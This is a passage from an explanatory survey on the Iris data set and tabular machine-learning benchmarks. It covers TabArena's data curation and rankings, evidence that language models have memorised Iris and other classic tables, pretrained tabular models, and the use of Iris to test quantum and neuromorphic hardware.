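Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, found this confusion in many published benchmarks. Studies had used the same name for tables with different columns or classes, or even a different quantity to predict. They cite a 2025 paper led by their co-author Andrej Tschalzev, *Unreflected use of tabular data repositories can undermine research quality*, for the point that new benchmarks repeat the shortcomings of old ones and often don't compare methods with the best available. Following that paper's advice, they included a strong automatic system as a reference, to show what a practitioner could easily achieve.

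To build their own benchmark, the team collected every data set from 13 earlier benchmark studies, which gave 1,053 different data set names. Two team members then examined the data sets by hand and kept 51. The table shows what they found.

| Finding | Data sets |
| --- | --- |
| Alternative versions of other data sets | 254 |
| – of these, generated from physics equations | 118 |
| – of these, generated from artificial test functions | 62 |
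| Too small, with a known publication date | 142 |
| – of these, published after 2010 | 4 |
| Images of handwritten digits or letters | at least 16 |
| Random split not appropriate | 68 |
| Kept | 51 |

Other data sets had restrictive licences or unclear origins, or came from studies that were not designed for prediction. The two reviewers stopped at the first clear reason to exclude a data set, so the count for each reason depends partly on what they noticed first. For example, they counted a data set that was both tiny and artificial under only one of those reasons.

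The figure of 68 matters most for earlier results. Of the 119 data sets that passed every other test, 68 don't suit a random split into training and test cases. If a table records sales over several years, for example, a random split lets a model learn from later sales to predict earlier ones, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

Only 9 of the 72 data sets in OpenML-CC18 met TabArena's criteria. TabArena did not exclude data sets for their age, and its 51 data sets include two old ones, the Pima diabetes data and German Credit.

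TabArena requires at least 500 training rows and trains on two thirds of each table, so a data set needs about 750 rows, five times as many as Iris has. Erickson and colleagues admit that some of their decisions were subjective. They publish their notes on every data set and invite corrections.

### Trees, neural networks and pretrained models

TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. If one method's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected probability that it does better on a data set is

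1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The table below gives ratings from the launch in June 2025, on a scale that sets an untuned random forest at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. "Ensembled" means the final prediction combines several versions of the model with different settings.

| Method | Type | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
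| RealMLP | neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | neural network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| TabPFNv2 | pretrained | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 |
| TabICL | pretrained | 1388 | – | – |
| Random forest | averaged trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Linear model | linear | 856 | 882 | 919 |
| Nearest neighbours | nearest neighbours | 456 | 607 | 684 |

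Boosted trees are decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A pretrained model has already learned from many other tables and can make predictions on a new one without further training.

The ranking depends on how much tuning and ensembling each method gets. CatBoost leads with default settings and after ordinary tuning, but RealMLP leads with ensembling. Its 37-point lead over LightGBM means it should win about 55% of the time. Against CatBoost with default settings, it should win 69% of the time, but it takes nearly a thousand times as long to train.

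The ratings understate how well the pretrained models perform. TabPFNv2 can handle only 33 of the 51 data sets, and on the rest it received the score of an untuned random forest. Even so, its tuned and ensembled version came first on 11 data sets, more than any other entry, while RealMLP came first on one. On those 33 data sets, TabPFNv2 was well ahead of the other methods.

Members of the TabArena team disclose that they helped develop RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFNv2. The developers of TabM and a few other rival models helped choose the range of settings to test, but the team itself set the ranges for LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests, partly from earlier work. The team's significance tests never separated the methods in the leading group, which always included at least one neural network and one boosted-tree method.

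Oh examined how secure such rankings are on ten leaderboards, using results up to December 2025. For each pair among the top 20 entries, the paper checked whether the one with the better mean score also met three conditions:

- It won on more than 60% of the data sets.
- Its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across data sets.
- Its breakdown point was above 20%.

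A comparison that failed any of these counted as fragile. In the invented example at the start, method A would pass on the size of its lead and its breakdown point, but fail on wins.

On TabArena's three groups of problems, between 58% and 61% of comparisons were fragile. Across all the leaderboards, the figure ranged from 39%, for a language model test with 57 subjects, to 75%, for forecasting methods scored by squared error. When Oh scored the same forecasts by absolute error, the figure fell to 62%, because squaring gives a few very large errors much more weight.

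Oh's figures make TabArena's rankings look less secure than they are. TabArena lists most models three times, with different amounts of tuning, so some of the pairs being compared are nearly the same method. For regression problems, where the target is a number instead of a class, Oh averaged the errors in their original units. That average depends mostly on the data sets with the largest numbers, such as house prices. TabArena's own Elo ratings don't have this problem, because they count only which method did better on each data set.

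### What stays the same across collections

The top positions in a ranking change easily because neighbouring models there are hard to separate. The broad order is more stable because a leading model can usually be told apart from a mediocre one. On Oh's language model test, the share of fragile comparisons fell as the analysis widened from the top 10 models to the top 60.

The tabular benchmarks also agree on some rankings. Random forests did better than linear models in both the 2014 comparison and TabArena, though the two used very different rules to choose their data. CatBoost came first under ordinary tuning in TabArena and also in an earlier benchmark by McElfresh and colleagues. Only 13 of that benchmark's data sets met TabArena's criteria, so CatBoost came first on two largely different sets of problems.

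Random forests no longer lead. When both methods are tuned and ensembled, CatBoost is 288 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 84% of the time. The 2014 comparison didn't include CatBoost or LightGBM, which came later, so this isn't evidence that its ranking failed to carry over.

A ranking for medium-sized tables may still be wrong for small ones, which are common in applied research. The typical brain imaging study in Varoquaux's survey had 89 cases, far too few for inclusion in OpenML-CC18 or TabArena. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix point out that logistic regression remains a standard choice in medicine and the psycho-social sciences for tables with few columns, partly because researchers there want to explain an outcome as well as predict it. They call for more neutral comparisons on large numbers of data sets. UCI's tables on hepatitis and heart disease, and the fish egg measurements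 that Fernández-Delgado and colleagues added from fisheries research, are much more like the data in these fields than TabArena's second-largest table, a survey of 129,880 airline customers.

Erickson and colleagues excluded small tables because avoiding overfitting matters more there and may require different methods. They plan to add them later with a separate testing procedure. They also note that many of the tiny data sets came from textbooks and tutorials. Only four of the 142 date from after 2010, which shows that people rarely add small tables to these benchmarks now. Researchers may still be collecting them, since many medical records are confidential and never reach a public archive.

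The 2014 comparison includes a ranking that gives small tables more weight, and the random forest comes first there too. But this ranking is weak evidence about small tables, because the weights fall linearly with size and the largest table has 130,064 rows. A table with 5,000 rows still gets 96% of the weight of a table with 150, so the result is almost the same as the ordinary average.

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues published their full results, so anyone could rank the 179 classifiers on the 55 small tables alone. That ranking would leave out the pretrained models, which did best on TabArena's smaller tables, because they didn't exist in 2014. A researcher with measurements from 90 patients needs a comparison that includes these models and uses small tables checked as carefully as TabArena's.

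## Language models that have memorised the table

TabPFNv2, the pretrained model that did best on TabArena's smaller tables, learned from artificial data, whereas language models such as GPT-4 learned from text on the web, where Iris is widely reproduced. An online encyclopaedia article prints all 150 rows, code repositories hold many copies of the file, and tutorials often print its first few lines. Holding back 50 flowers as a test set doesn't hide them from a language model, because its training data already contained them along with their species.

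Researchers call this contamination. Unlike adaptive overfitting, it doesn't require anyone to choose a method by its test score, so even a model tested only once can get an inflated result.

In *Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms*, Ono and Lee (2024) rewrote table rows as sentences and trained language models to classify them. Their four baseline data sets were Iris, Wine, diabetes and Titanic, a passenger list used to predict who survived the sinking. The clearest evidence of memorisation in larger models comes from these same tables.

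### Asking a model to continue the file

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tables. Six were freely available online before 2021, and the other five were newer or not openly posted. They used four tests:

- **Header:** the model gets the first few rows of the file and must continue it.
- **Row completion:** it gets a run of rows from a random place and must give the next row exactly.
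- **Missing value:** it gets one row without its most distinctive value and must supply that value.
- **First token:** it gets a run of rows, and only the first token of the next row (a number or part of one) counts.

Measurements vary partly at random, so nobody can work out the exact next row from the rows before it. A model that consistently reproduces the next row exactly must have learned the rows in training. Failure is weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned them, because it may have stored rows that the prompt didn't elicit.

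| Table | Rows completed by GPT-3.5 | Rows completed by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 |
| Titanic | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 |
| Pima diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| FICO credit records | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic (2022) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |

GPT-4 could also write out the whole Iris file after reading its first couple of lines. In the first-token test, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the best ordinary prediction method. The missing-value test wasn't possible on Iris because no column has enough distinct values. Some Iris rows are nearly identical, so a model could complete a few by luck, but luck can't explain why GPT-4 completed 92% of them.

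The researchers' software reported that 1.99% of the lines in their Iris file, or three out of 151, were duplicates. This matches the uncorrected UCI file, while Fisher's own table has only one duplicate. The copy GPT-4 reproduced so well was therefore probably the uncorrected UCI version, which has two wrong rows.

Both models could continue the Adult file from its first rows but couldn't complete rows from the middle, perhaps because tutorials print only the beginning. They showed no sign of having memorised the FICO table, which people can download only after registering.

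Five open models gave similar results. All five showed evidence of having memorised random Iris rows, but most could reproduce only the opening lines of the other old tables, if anything.

### Accuracy on memorised and newer tables

Bordt and colleagues then measured how much memorisation inflates accuracy. They put 20 labelled rows in the prompt and asked the model to classify another row. They repeated this with four versions of each table:

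- **Original:** the values and column names from the file, with the data set's name in the prompt.
- **Altered:** the same, but with small changes to the digits, so that a flower measuring 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 cm becomes 5.2, 3.4, 1.3 and 0.2.
- **Reworded:** the altered values with new rounding and column names, and no mention of the data set.
- **Standardised:** every column rescaled to the same mean and spread, with names like X1 and codes for the classes.

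They checked that these changes didn't make the classification problem itself noticeably harder. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on nine of their ten data sets.

| Table | Original | Altered | Reworded | Standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Memorised* | | | | |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Pima diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
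| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| *Newer or not openly posted* | | | | |
| Census income, 2022 | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Intensive care patients | 69% | 71% | 71% | 55% |
| FICO credit records | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% |
| Census travel, 2022 | 62% | 62% | 65% | 48% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.4 points on the five memorised tables when the researchers reworded them, and didn't fall on the four newer ones. Titanic accounts for half of the average drop. GPT-4 scored 96% on the original passenger list, compared with 79% for logistic regression, but its lead almost disappeared once the researchers changed the names and other details.

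Iris is the most thoroughly memorised table, but memorisation can't raise its scores much, because logistic regression already gets 97%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% when the digits changed, a difference of only about six flowers, or two standard errors. The other three models also lost accuracy, with GPT-3.5 falling from 98% to 95%, Llama 3.1 70B from 97% to 93%, and Gemma 2 27B from 99% to 92%. The four results aren't independent, but together they make chance a less likely explanation.

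The effect is larger in forecasting. When GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the NASDAQ stock index, its average error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which the data didn't cover. The 2022 error was slightly higher than the error from repeating the previous day's value.

### Recalled rows, knowledge of irises, or learning

A language model can classify an iris correctly in three ways. It may have memorised the flower's row, it may use the fact, learned from other text, that virginica has longer petals than versicolor, or it may learn a rule from the labelled flowers in the prompt, as an ordinary classifier does. A few tests together can distinguish all three, but no single test can.

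| Test | Recall helps | Knowledge helps | Prompt examples help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete a row exactly | yes | hardly | hardly |
| Name a species missing from the examples | yes | yes | no |
| Classify altered flowers | partly | yes | yes |
| Classify newly measured flowers | no | yes | yes |
| Classify standardised, unnamed data | hardly | no | yes |

GPT-4 still classified 92% of the Iris flowers correctly when their measurements were standardised, so most of its score doesn't depend on recalling the table or knowing botany. Iris is an easy case for learning from examples because it has only four measurements. Bordt and colleagues also tried artificial two-class problems. With two measurements and 20 examples, GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression. With eight measurements, it needed 200 examples to match nearest neighbours, and logistic regression was still better.

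The altered version doesn't rule out recall completely, because a model might recognise a flower whose measurements have changed by a millimetre and recall the original's species. The model's knowledge may also come from the table itself. GPT-3.5, for example, could generate California housing records that had realistic correlations but weren't copies of real rows.

Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki used the missing-species test in a 2026 paper on why language models do badly on tables. For Iris, this would mean showing the model labelled examples of setosa and versicolor, then asking it to classify all three species. A method that learns only from the examples can't name virginica, so it would get all of those flowers wrong. According to Engineer's Codex, the model classified the missing class almost perfectly on contaminated data sets, and the researchers left those data sets out of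 their main analysis. Engineer's Codex mentions Iris as probably contaminated but doesn't list the data sets that failed. A botanist who had never read Fisher's paper could also pass this test, so a pass doesn't show whether a model has memorised the table or knows about irises from other sources.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (ArXivIQ, 2026) reports that the number of input dimensions made accuracy collapse on the remaining data. This agrees with the earlier results on artificial problems.

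### Newer open models

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the row-completion test on newer open models. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows, Qwen-7B 109, Llama-8B 5 and Qwen-14B 1. The paper also reports that no model got any first tokens right, which must be an error for Qwen-32B, since a correct row starts with a correct token.

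They wanted a more sensitive test, so they wrote multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a real row with one value hidden and offers five options for that value, so random guessing gets 20% right.

| Model | Real Iris rows | Columns shuffled separately | Names removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama-8B | 35% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen-7B | 40% | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen-14B | 47% | 19% | 19% |
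| Qwen-32B | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| Llama-70B | 53% | 25% | 17% |

Silvestri and colleagues report contamination in the four Qwen and Llama models with the highest scores. Llama-8B's accuracy of 35% wasn't significant at their 1% level, probably because the test was small. Their general design has 200 questions of each kind, but every accuracy they report for Iris is a multiple of 1/75, after rounding, which suggests they used only 75 of each kind for Iris.

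These scores don't show that the models recalled rows from the table. One sample question hides the sepal length of a setosa and offers 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0 cm. No setosa in the table has a sepal longer than 5.8 cm, so a model that knows roughly how big setosa is can eliminate three options and guess between the other two. If most of the questions are like this, that knowledge alone would give a score of about 50%. The researchers count any advantage over random guessing as contamination, even if it comes from this kind of knowledge.

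Both studies found stronger signs of memorisation in larger models, so the strongest models of 2026 can probably reproduce Iris at least as well as GPT-4 could.

### Language models trained on tables

Some developers train language models further on millions of tables from the web. Tabula-8B, for example, is Llama 3 trained further on about 4 million such tables. Its developers acknowledged that up to a third of their benchmark tables might also be in the training data, but expected this to have little effect.

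In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) retested the model on 165 data sets and searched its training tables for the data sets on which it did best. It scored 99.6% on a table about women's employment, and all 753 of the table's rows were in the training data with their labels. They found some form of contamination in eight of the ten highest-scoring data sets.

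For one of the eight, the model has to give the day of the week on which someone exercised, given the date. None of the rows they searched for were in the training data, but a sample date appeared with the correct weekday in 844 records from unrelated tables. A search for copied rows would miss this. Knowing the weekday of a date is arguably general knowledge rather than contamination, but either way the score doesn't show that the model can learn from a table.

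A version of Llama 3 trained on general instructions, but not on any tables, reached 92% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy on the 119 ordinary classification tasks. On 65 of the 165 data sets, Tabula-8B did no better than always guessing the most common class. Gorla and Puduppully looked for contamination mainly in the data sets with the highest scores, so their results don't show how common it is across the benchmark.

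Developers sometimes cite a model's behaviour as evidence that it isn't relying on recall. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) points out that its model's accuracy depends strongly on how many example rows it gets. This shows that the model uses the examples, but it could still be recalling some answers.

### Training on artificial tables

TabPFN avoids the problem by training on artificial data. Its developers generate each table from a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on some of the others plus noise. They use some variables as columns and one as the class, then train the model to predict the hidden labels of some rows from the rows whose labels are shown. *TabClustPFN* (2026) gives the number of artificial tables as about 130 million. The trained model takes the labelled and new irises together as input and predicts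 the species of the new ones in a single pass.

Such a model can't have memorised Iris, but real tables can still influence it indirectly. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), Prior Labs trained about 100 versions with different settings, scored them on its own validation tables, and used the results to search for better settings. This could cause some adaptive overfitting, but that is a much smaller risk than having the answers in the training data.

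These models rank at the top even when trained only on artificial data. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version, which also trained only on artificial tables, leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, which means it wins at least 76% of the time against each of them. The newer version 3.5 also uses only artificial data, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026).

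Real tables may contain patterns that the artificial ones lack, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding them. Prior Labs continued training one version of TabPFN-2.5 on 43 real tables, after removing any that overlapped with TabArena, and the model's scores improved further.

### Searching 300,000 tables for copies

In *FlexTab*, Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 300,000 real tables and checked those tables against 158 test tables in two ways.

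In the first check, they turned each cell into a number with a hash function, which gives identical text the same number, and added up the numbers in each row. Two rows with the same values get the same total even if their columns are in a different order. They flagged eight test tables in which at least 10% of the rows matched rows in a training table with the same number of columns.

Small differences in format can defeat this check. UCI's copy of Iris puts "Iris-" before each species name, as in "Iris-setosa", and R's copy uses only "setosa", "versicolor" and "virginica", so no row in one copy would match a row in the other.

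For the second check, they used a neural network to estimate how much any two tables overlap. Many of its matches were false, because large tables of numbers often share values by chance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the three closest matches for each test table, then manually checked the ones it accepted. This brought the total to 25 contaminated test tables, 15 of them from TabArena.

To see whether the overlap had raised FlexTab's scores, the researchers compared it with TabPFN-2.6, which was trained only on artificial data. On two mostly numerical benchmarks, FlexTab's median score was 0.2 points below TabPFN's on clean tables and 0.3 points below on contaminated ones. The researchers suggest that the overlap had little effect because FlexTab was trained on each table only a few times, each time to predict a randomly chosen column. The comparison includes only 21 contaminated tables,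 so it could have missed a moderate effect.

In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) propose a more direct test. They train a model on known tables, then give it multiple-choice questions with uninformative examples, so it can beat chance only by using what it has memorised.

### What a memorised table is still good for

Silvestri and colleagues write that contaminated data sets "need not be discarded", as long as researchers report the problem and treat the scores as possibly too high. For most uses of Iris, contamination doesn't matter. A linear discriminant, for example, starts with no information about irises, so its cross-validated score means the same as it did before language models existed.

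Teachers can still use the table, but homework needs more care because a student can get the standard Iris results from a chatbot without analysing anything. Small changes to the measurements, like those in the altered version, would help a teacher spot results copied from the original table.

Iris can still expose a faulty program. But when a language model both writes the program and reports the result, someone needs to run the code, because the model may repeat a familiar result from memory without computing it.

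Researchers could use Iris to check memorisation tests. Silvestri and colleagues used a newly generated table to make sure their method didn't find contamination where there was none. Iris would be the opposite check, because a good test should detect memorisation of Iris in a model known to reproduce the file.

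## Iris as a test for quantum and brain-inspired hardware

Iris is still a research benchmark for new kinds of hardware. An experimental chip's main limitation is how little data it can handle, and Iris is small enough to fit, with four measurements on each of 150 flowers. Contamination doesn't affect a chip that starts with untrained weights.

### Why the table fits

Quantum processors store information in qubits, which have two levels and can be in a combination of both. A common design gives each measurement its own qubit, so an iris, with four measurements, needs four qubits. Most researchers simulate quantum circuits on ordinary computers. *Performance Analysis of Quantum Support Vector Classifiers and Quantum Neural Networks* (Villalba-Ferreiro, Mosqueira-Rey and Alvarez-Estevez, 2025) reports that these computers can simulate at most 30 to 50 qubits.

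The small number of flowers also helps, because a quantum kernel method runs a circuit for each pair of training cases to measure how similar they are. With 120 training flowers there are 7,140 pairs, while the 60,000 training digits in MNIST would give about 1.8 billion.

Memristors are components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so they can store a neural network's weights. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) examines how different memristor models affect training. It uses Iris and a breast cancer data set because detailed circuit simulation takes a lot of computation, and its networks have as few as two hidden neurons.

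Spiking networks compute with brief pulses. Stromatias (2011), in *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks*, calls Iris one of the most widely used classification benchmarks for them. In the network described there, eight input neurons encode each measurement. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different value, and a stronger response produces an earlier pulse. A value of 3.2, for example, makes one neuron fire at 1 millisecond and two others at 5 and 8. The timing of the network's output pulse indicates the species, at about 15 milliseconds for setosa, 20 for versicolor and 25 for virginica.

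### One flower in a three-level quantum system

Roca-Jerat, Román-Roche and Zueco (2023), in *Qudit Machine Learning*, simulated a classifier made from a single quantum system with a few energy levels. With three levels, each can stand for one species. The simplest version works like this:

1. **Scaling.** Multiply each of the four measurements by a weight and add a constant. Training sets the weights and constants.
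2. **Encoding.** Start the system in level 0 (setosa) and apply two microwave pulses. The first moves it partly to level 1 (versicolor), and the second moves part of that on to level 2 (virginica). Two of the scaled measurements set the angles θ₀ and θ₁, which control how much each pulse moves. The other two set the pulses' phases.
3. **Reading out.** Measure the level many times and choose the species whose level comes up most often.

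The probabilities of the three levels are

P₀ = cos²(θ₀/2), P₁ = sin²(θ₀/2) cos²(θ₁/2), P₂ = sin²(θ₀/2) sin²(θ₁/2)

If a flower's angles are 120° and 60°, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19, so the answer is versicolor.

The phases don't appear in these formulas, so this version doesn't use two of the four measurements. The choice between versicolor and virginica depends only on the measurement that sets θ₁, because P₂/P₁ = tan²(θ₁/2). If the columns were in their usual order, that measurement was petal length.

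The researchers trained the quantum system on 30 flowers and tested it on the other 120. It classified 115 correctly (95.8%) in each of 100 training runs. Cutoffs on petal length alone do about as well, classifying 95.3% of the full table correctly.

Roca-Jerat and colleagues noticed the lost information and fixed this by starting the system in an equal combination of all three levels, which makes the phases matter. In simulations with realistic noise, the best runs got 117 to 119 of the 120 test flowers right. These scores are optimistic because they are the best of 50 runs, and whenever a run improved the test accuracy, the next one started from its settings, so the search relied on the test flowers. The researchers don't claim their system is better than others.

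### Scores beside a linear classifier

Fisher's discriminant classifies 98.0% of the flowers correctly in ten-fold cross-validation and should do nearly as well with 120 training flowers. With only ten training flowers per species, it should classify about 97% of the rest correctly, according to a standard approximation for normally distributed classes.

The spiking network is less accurate on new flowers than its published score. Stromatias trained it on 30 flowers and reports 91.6% accuracy, but that figure covers all 150 flowers, including those 30. The network made 12.6 errors on average. Training continued until it fitted the 30 flowers closely, so practically all the errors must be among the other 120, which gives an accuracy of about 89.5% on those. The thesis compares the network only with other spiking networks. The main achievement of the work was to train connections with just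 eight possible weights and eight possible delays, which would be cheap to build. Stromatias ran only a much smaller problem on an actual chip.

Magid, Ertem and Suzuki (2026), in *OQMD*, simulated four-qubit classifiers with different numbers of CNOT gates. A CNOT gate acts on two qubits and can entangle them, so that describing each qubit separately does not fully describe the pair. On current hardware, these gates have error rates 10 to 100 times higher than single-qubit gates. The team added trainable rotations just before the measurement to see whether these rotations could raise accuracy without more CNOT gates.

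With the rotations, the best scores on 30 test flowers were 83% with no CNOT gates, 96% with nine and 67% with 18. Magid and colleagues ran each setup from 50 random starting points and highlighted the best test score, so even the 96% overstates the circuit's accuracy. For the largest circuit, the best run classified three more flowers correctly with the rotations than without them.

Villalba-Ferreiro and colleagues give a more reliable comparison because they averaged 500 runs for their kernel methods. An ordinary support vector classifier got 95.98% accuracy and the best quantum kernel got 95.89%, a difference of about one flower in a thousand. A variational classifier, which trains the quantum circuit itself, got 92.33%.

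The team argues that quantum models gain an advantage as problems get harder. They base this on a second data set, a simplified task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, where the variational classifier scored 93.4% and the support vector classifier 91.3%, but two data sets can't establish a trend. They also report the best of several circuit designs, while they seem to have left the support vector classifier at its default setting.

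| Work | Training and test flowers | Accuracy | Linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stromatias | 30 and 120 | 89.5%, recalculated | about 97% |
| Roca-Jerat and colleagues, simplest version | 30 and 120 | 95.8% | about 97% |
| Villalba-Ferreiro and colleagues, quantum kernel | 120 and 30 | 95.9% | about 98% |
| Magid and colleagues, nine CNOT gates | 120 and 30 | 96%, best of 50 | about 98% |
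| *Classification using quantum kernels in a radial basis function network* | 105 and 45 | 100% | 97.8% |

The linear classifier in the last row is a support vector machine from the same paper, where two conventional neural networks also got 100%.

### "Better than classical?"

In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) examined how researchers test quantum machine learning and then ran a much larger comparison. All three worked at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

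A search for quantum machine learning papers with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract found 55 relevant ones. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't. The search word favours positive results, but other search terms gave similar results.

Selective reporting could produce this pattern even if quantum models were worse. Suppose classical models average 65% accuracy, and quantum models average 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each researcher tries 20 quantum models and publishes the best one. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published quantum models average about 74%. If nobody searches for the best classical model in the same way, quantum models will look more accurate than classical ones in the published results.

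Bowles and colleagues also criticise the use of borrowed data sets, with MNIST as their main example. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while quantum simulations can typically handle only tens of inputs. In a random sample of 15 papers, more than half reduced the images first, and only four used all ten digits. Using fewer digits can make the task trivial, since a linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 almost perfectly. Shrinking the images can also make the test invalid, because at 4 by 4 pixels, 70% of the test images are identical to training images. Scores on the original MNIST don't show what counts as a good result on these reduced versions.

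Iris needs less cutting down, but some researchers do it anyway. *Dissipative realization of a quantum distance-based classifier using open quantum walks* (2026) uses only the sepal measurements of setosa and versicolor, which leaves 100 flowers that a straight line can separate by species.

For their own comparison, Bowles and colleagues simulated 12 influential quantum models on 160 small data sets, most of them artificial. They tuned both the quantum and the classical models. The quantum models belonged to three families, and in each family the standard classical counterpart had the best average rank.

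Nearly all the quantum models did badly at separating points on either side of a flat boundary, which should have been the easiest task. Many encode measurements as rotation angles, so their predictions are periodic, which may not suit such a boundary. The team suggests that these models might do much better on separable data that form round clusters. The iris species are more like clusters, so a good score on Iris doesn't show that a model can handle other linear problems.

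### Removing the entanglement

An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any number of unentangled qubits because it can treat each one separately, so a model that works just as well without entanglement doesn't need a quantum computer.

Bowles and colleagues therefore tested versions of the quantum models without entanglement. An unentangled kernel method ranked above all the quantum kernels and below only the ordinary support vector machine. The best quantum neural network, a hybrid with classical layers, was just as accurate when they removed its entangling gates. Two others became less accurate, though a better design without entanglement might have avoided the drop. The best quantum kernel that Villalba-Ferreiro and colleagues found for Iris also had no entanglement.

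Later studies mostly agree. *Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Methods for Classification* (2026) finds no significant difference on real data between quantum kernels and a tuned classical one. The quantum kernel with entanglement beat the one without it only on a data set built for the purpose. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) finds that removing entanglement from its quantum kernel made no significant difference on any of six clinical data sets, including Pima diabetes. When the simulation included noise and a realistic number of measurements, the quantum kernel no longer matched the best classical model on any of the six.

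*Tailor Made Embeddings for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) responds to the finding that, among the quantum neural networks, those that store data in the amplitudes of a quantum state had done worst. It uses a trained neural network to prepare the data for this kind of storage and reports 98.5% accuracy. An ordinary network given the same prepared data reached 99.7%, so the quantum model made five times as many errors.

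*Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026), a review, however, describes an experiment in which a photonic chip, which computes with light, did better in some cases than standard classical kernels. The hardware experiments it covers are small. The comparison by Bowles and colleagues used at most 18 qubits and favoured older, widely cited models, so it can't show what larger machines or newer designs will do.

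### Checking that a device works

The builders of a new chip first need to know whether it computes as designed. Iris is useful for this because the data are free, the correct species are known and an engineer can trace any wrong answer to a particular flower. This kind of check doesn't require high accuracy. *NeuroCoreX* (2025) describes a spiking network that classified small images of digits with only 68% accuracy, both in a software simulator and on the chip. The test was meant to check that the chip's neurons and connections worked correctly.

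In *Neuromorphic Processor Employing FPGA Technology with Universal Interconnections*, Harlikar, Badawy and Date (2025) built a spiking network with four input neurons and three output neurons on a reprogrammable chip and tested it on Iris. For this test, they mainly report recorded signals, circuit size and power use (0.113 watts).

Giving the same answer for each flower is stronger evidence that a chip matches its simulator than having the same accuracy, because both could classify 68% of the flowers correctly but make different errors. If they agree on all 150 flowers, they probably disagree on fewer than 2% of similar flowers.

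Hardware can score well on Iris despite serious faults. A chip with its sepal inputs disconnected could still get about 96%, because petal width alone is enough to reach that accuracy. The simplest version of the three-level system scored almost as well while ignoring half the measurements. A high Iris score also can't confirm that a processor's entangling gates work, since models without them do just as well.

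### Claiming an advantage

A working device may still have no advantage over an ordinary computer. Iris can't show an advantage in accuracy, because Fisher's discriminant makes too few errors for any other method to be measurably better. Some researchers instead claim that their device needs fewer parameters.

In *Algorithmic Advantage on a Gate-Based Photonic Quantum Neural Network*, McKiernan and Sapienza (2026) ran a two-parameter quantum circuit on a photonic chip and an IBM processor. One task was to tell versicolor from virginica by petal length and width. The circuit did better than an ordinary neural network with two weights. They call this an algorithmic advantage but not a full quantum advantage, because ordinary computers can easily simulate the circuit.

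The ordinary network is handicapped because it has two inputs and two weights but no adjustable constant, so its boundary must pass through the point where both measurements are zero. A third parameter would allow any straight line. A single cutoff on petal width has only one parameter and classifies 94 of the 100 flowers correctly. Bowles and colleagues chose not to match models by parameter count, because parameters have different functions in different designs.

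McKiernan and Sapienza report accuracies of up to 100% and do not describe a separate test set. No rule based only on petal length and width can classify all 100 versicolor and virginica flowers correctly, because versicolor flower 71 has the same petal measurements as virginica flowers 127 and 139.

Speed and energy are more promising reasons to build new hardware, but Iris is too small to test either well. In a simulated run of the chip that Harlikar and colleagues built, loading the settings and inputs over a slow serial link took about 31 milliseconds. Classification takes five clock cycles, or 50 billionths of a second, so a chip that classified a thousand times faster would finish the whole job in almost the same time.

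## Calls to retire classic data sets, and what replaced them

Teachers and software authors choose the examples that beginners see first, so they have more reason to care about Iris's history and how it works in a classroom than an engineer who uses it to test a new chip. Some of them now want to replace Iris. Critics have raised quite different objections to two other classic data sets, Boston housing and Pima diabetes.

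### The case against Iris

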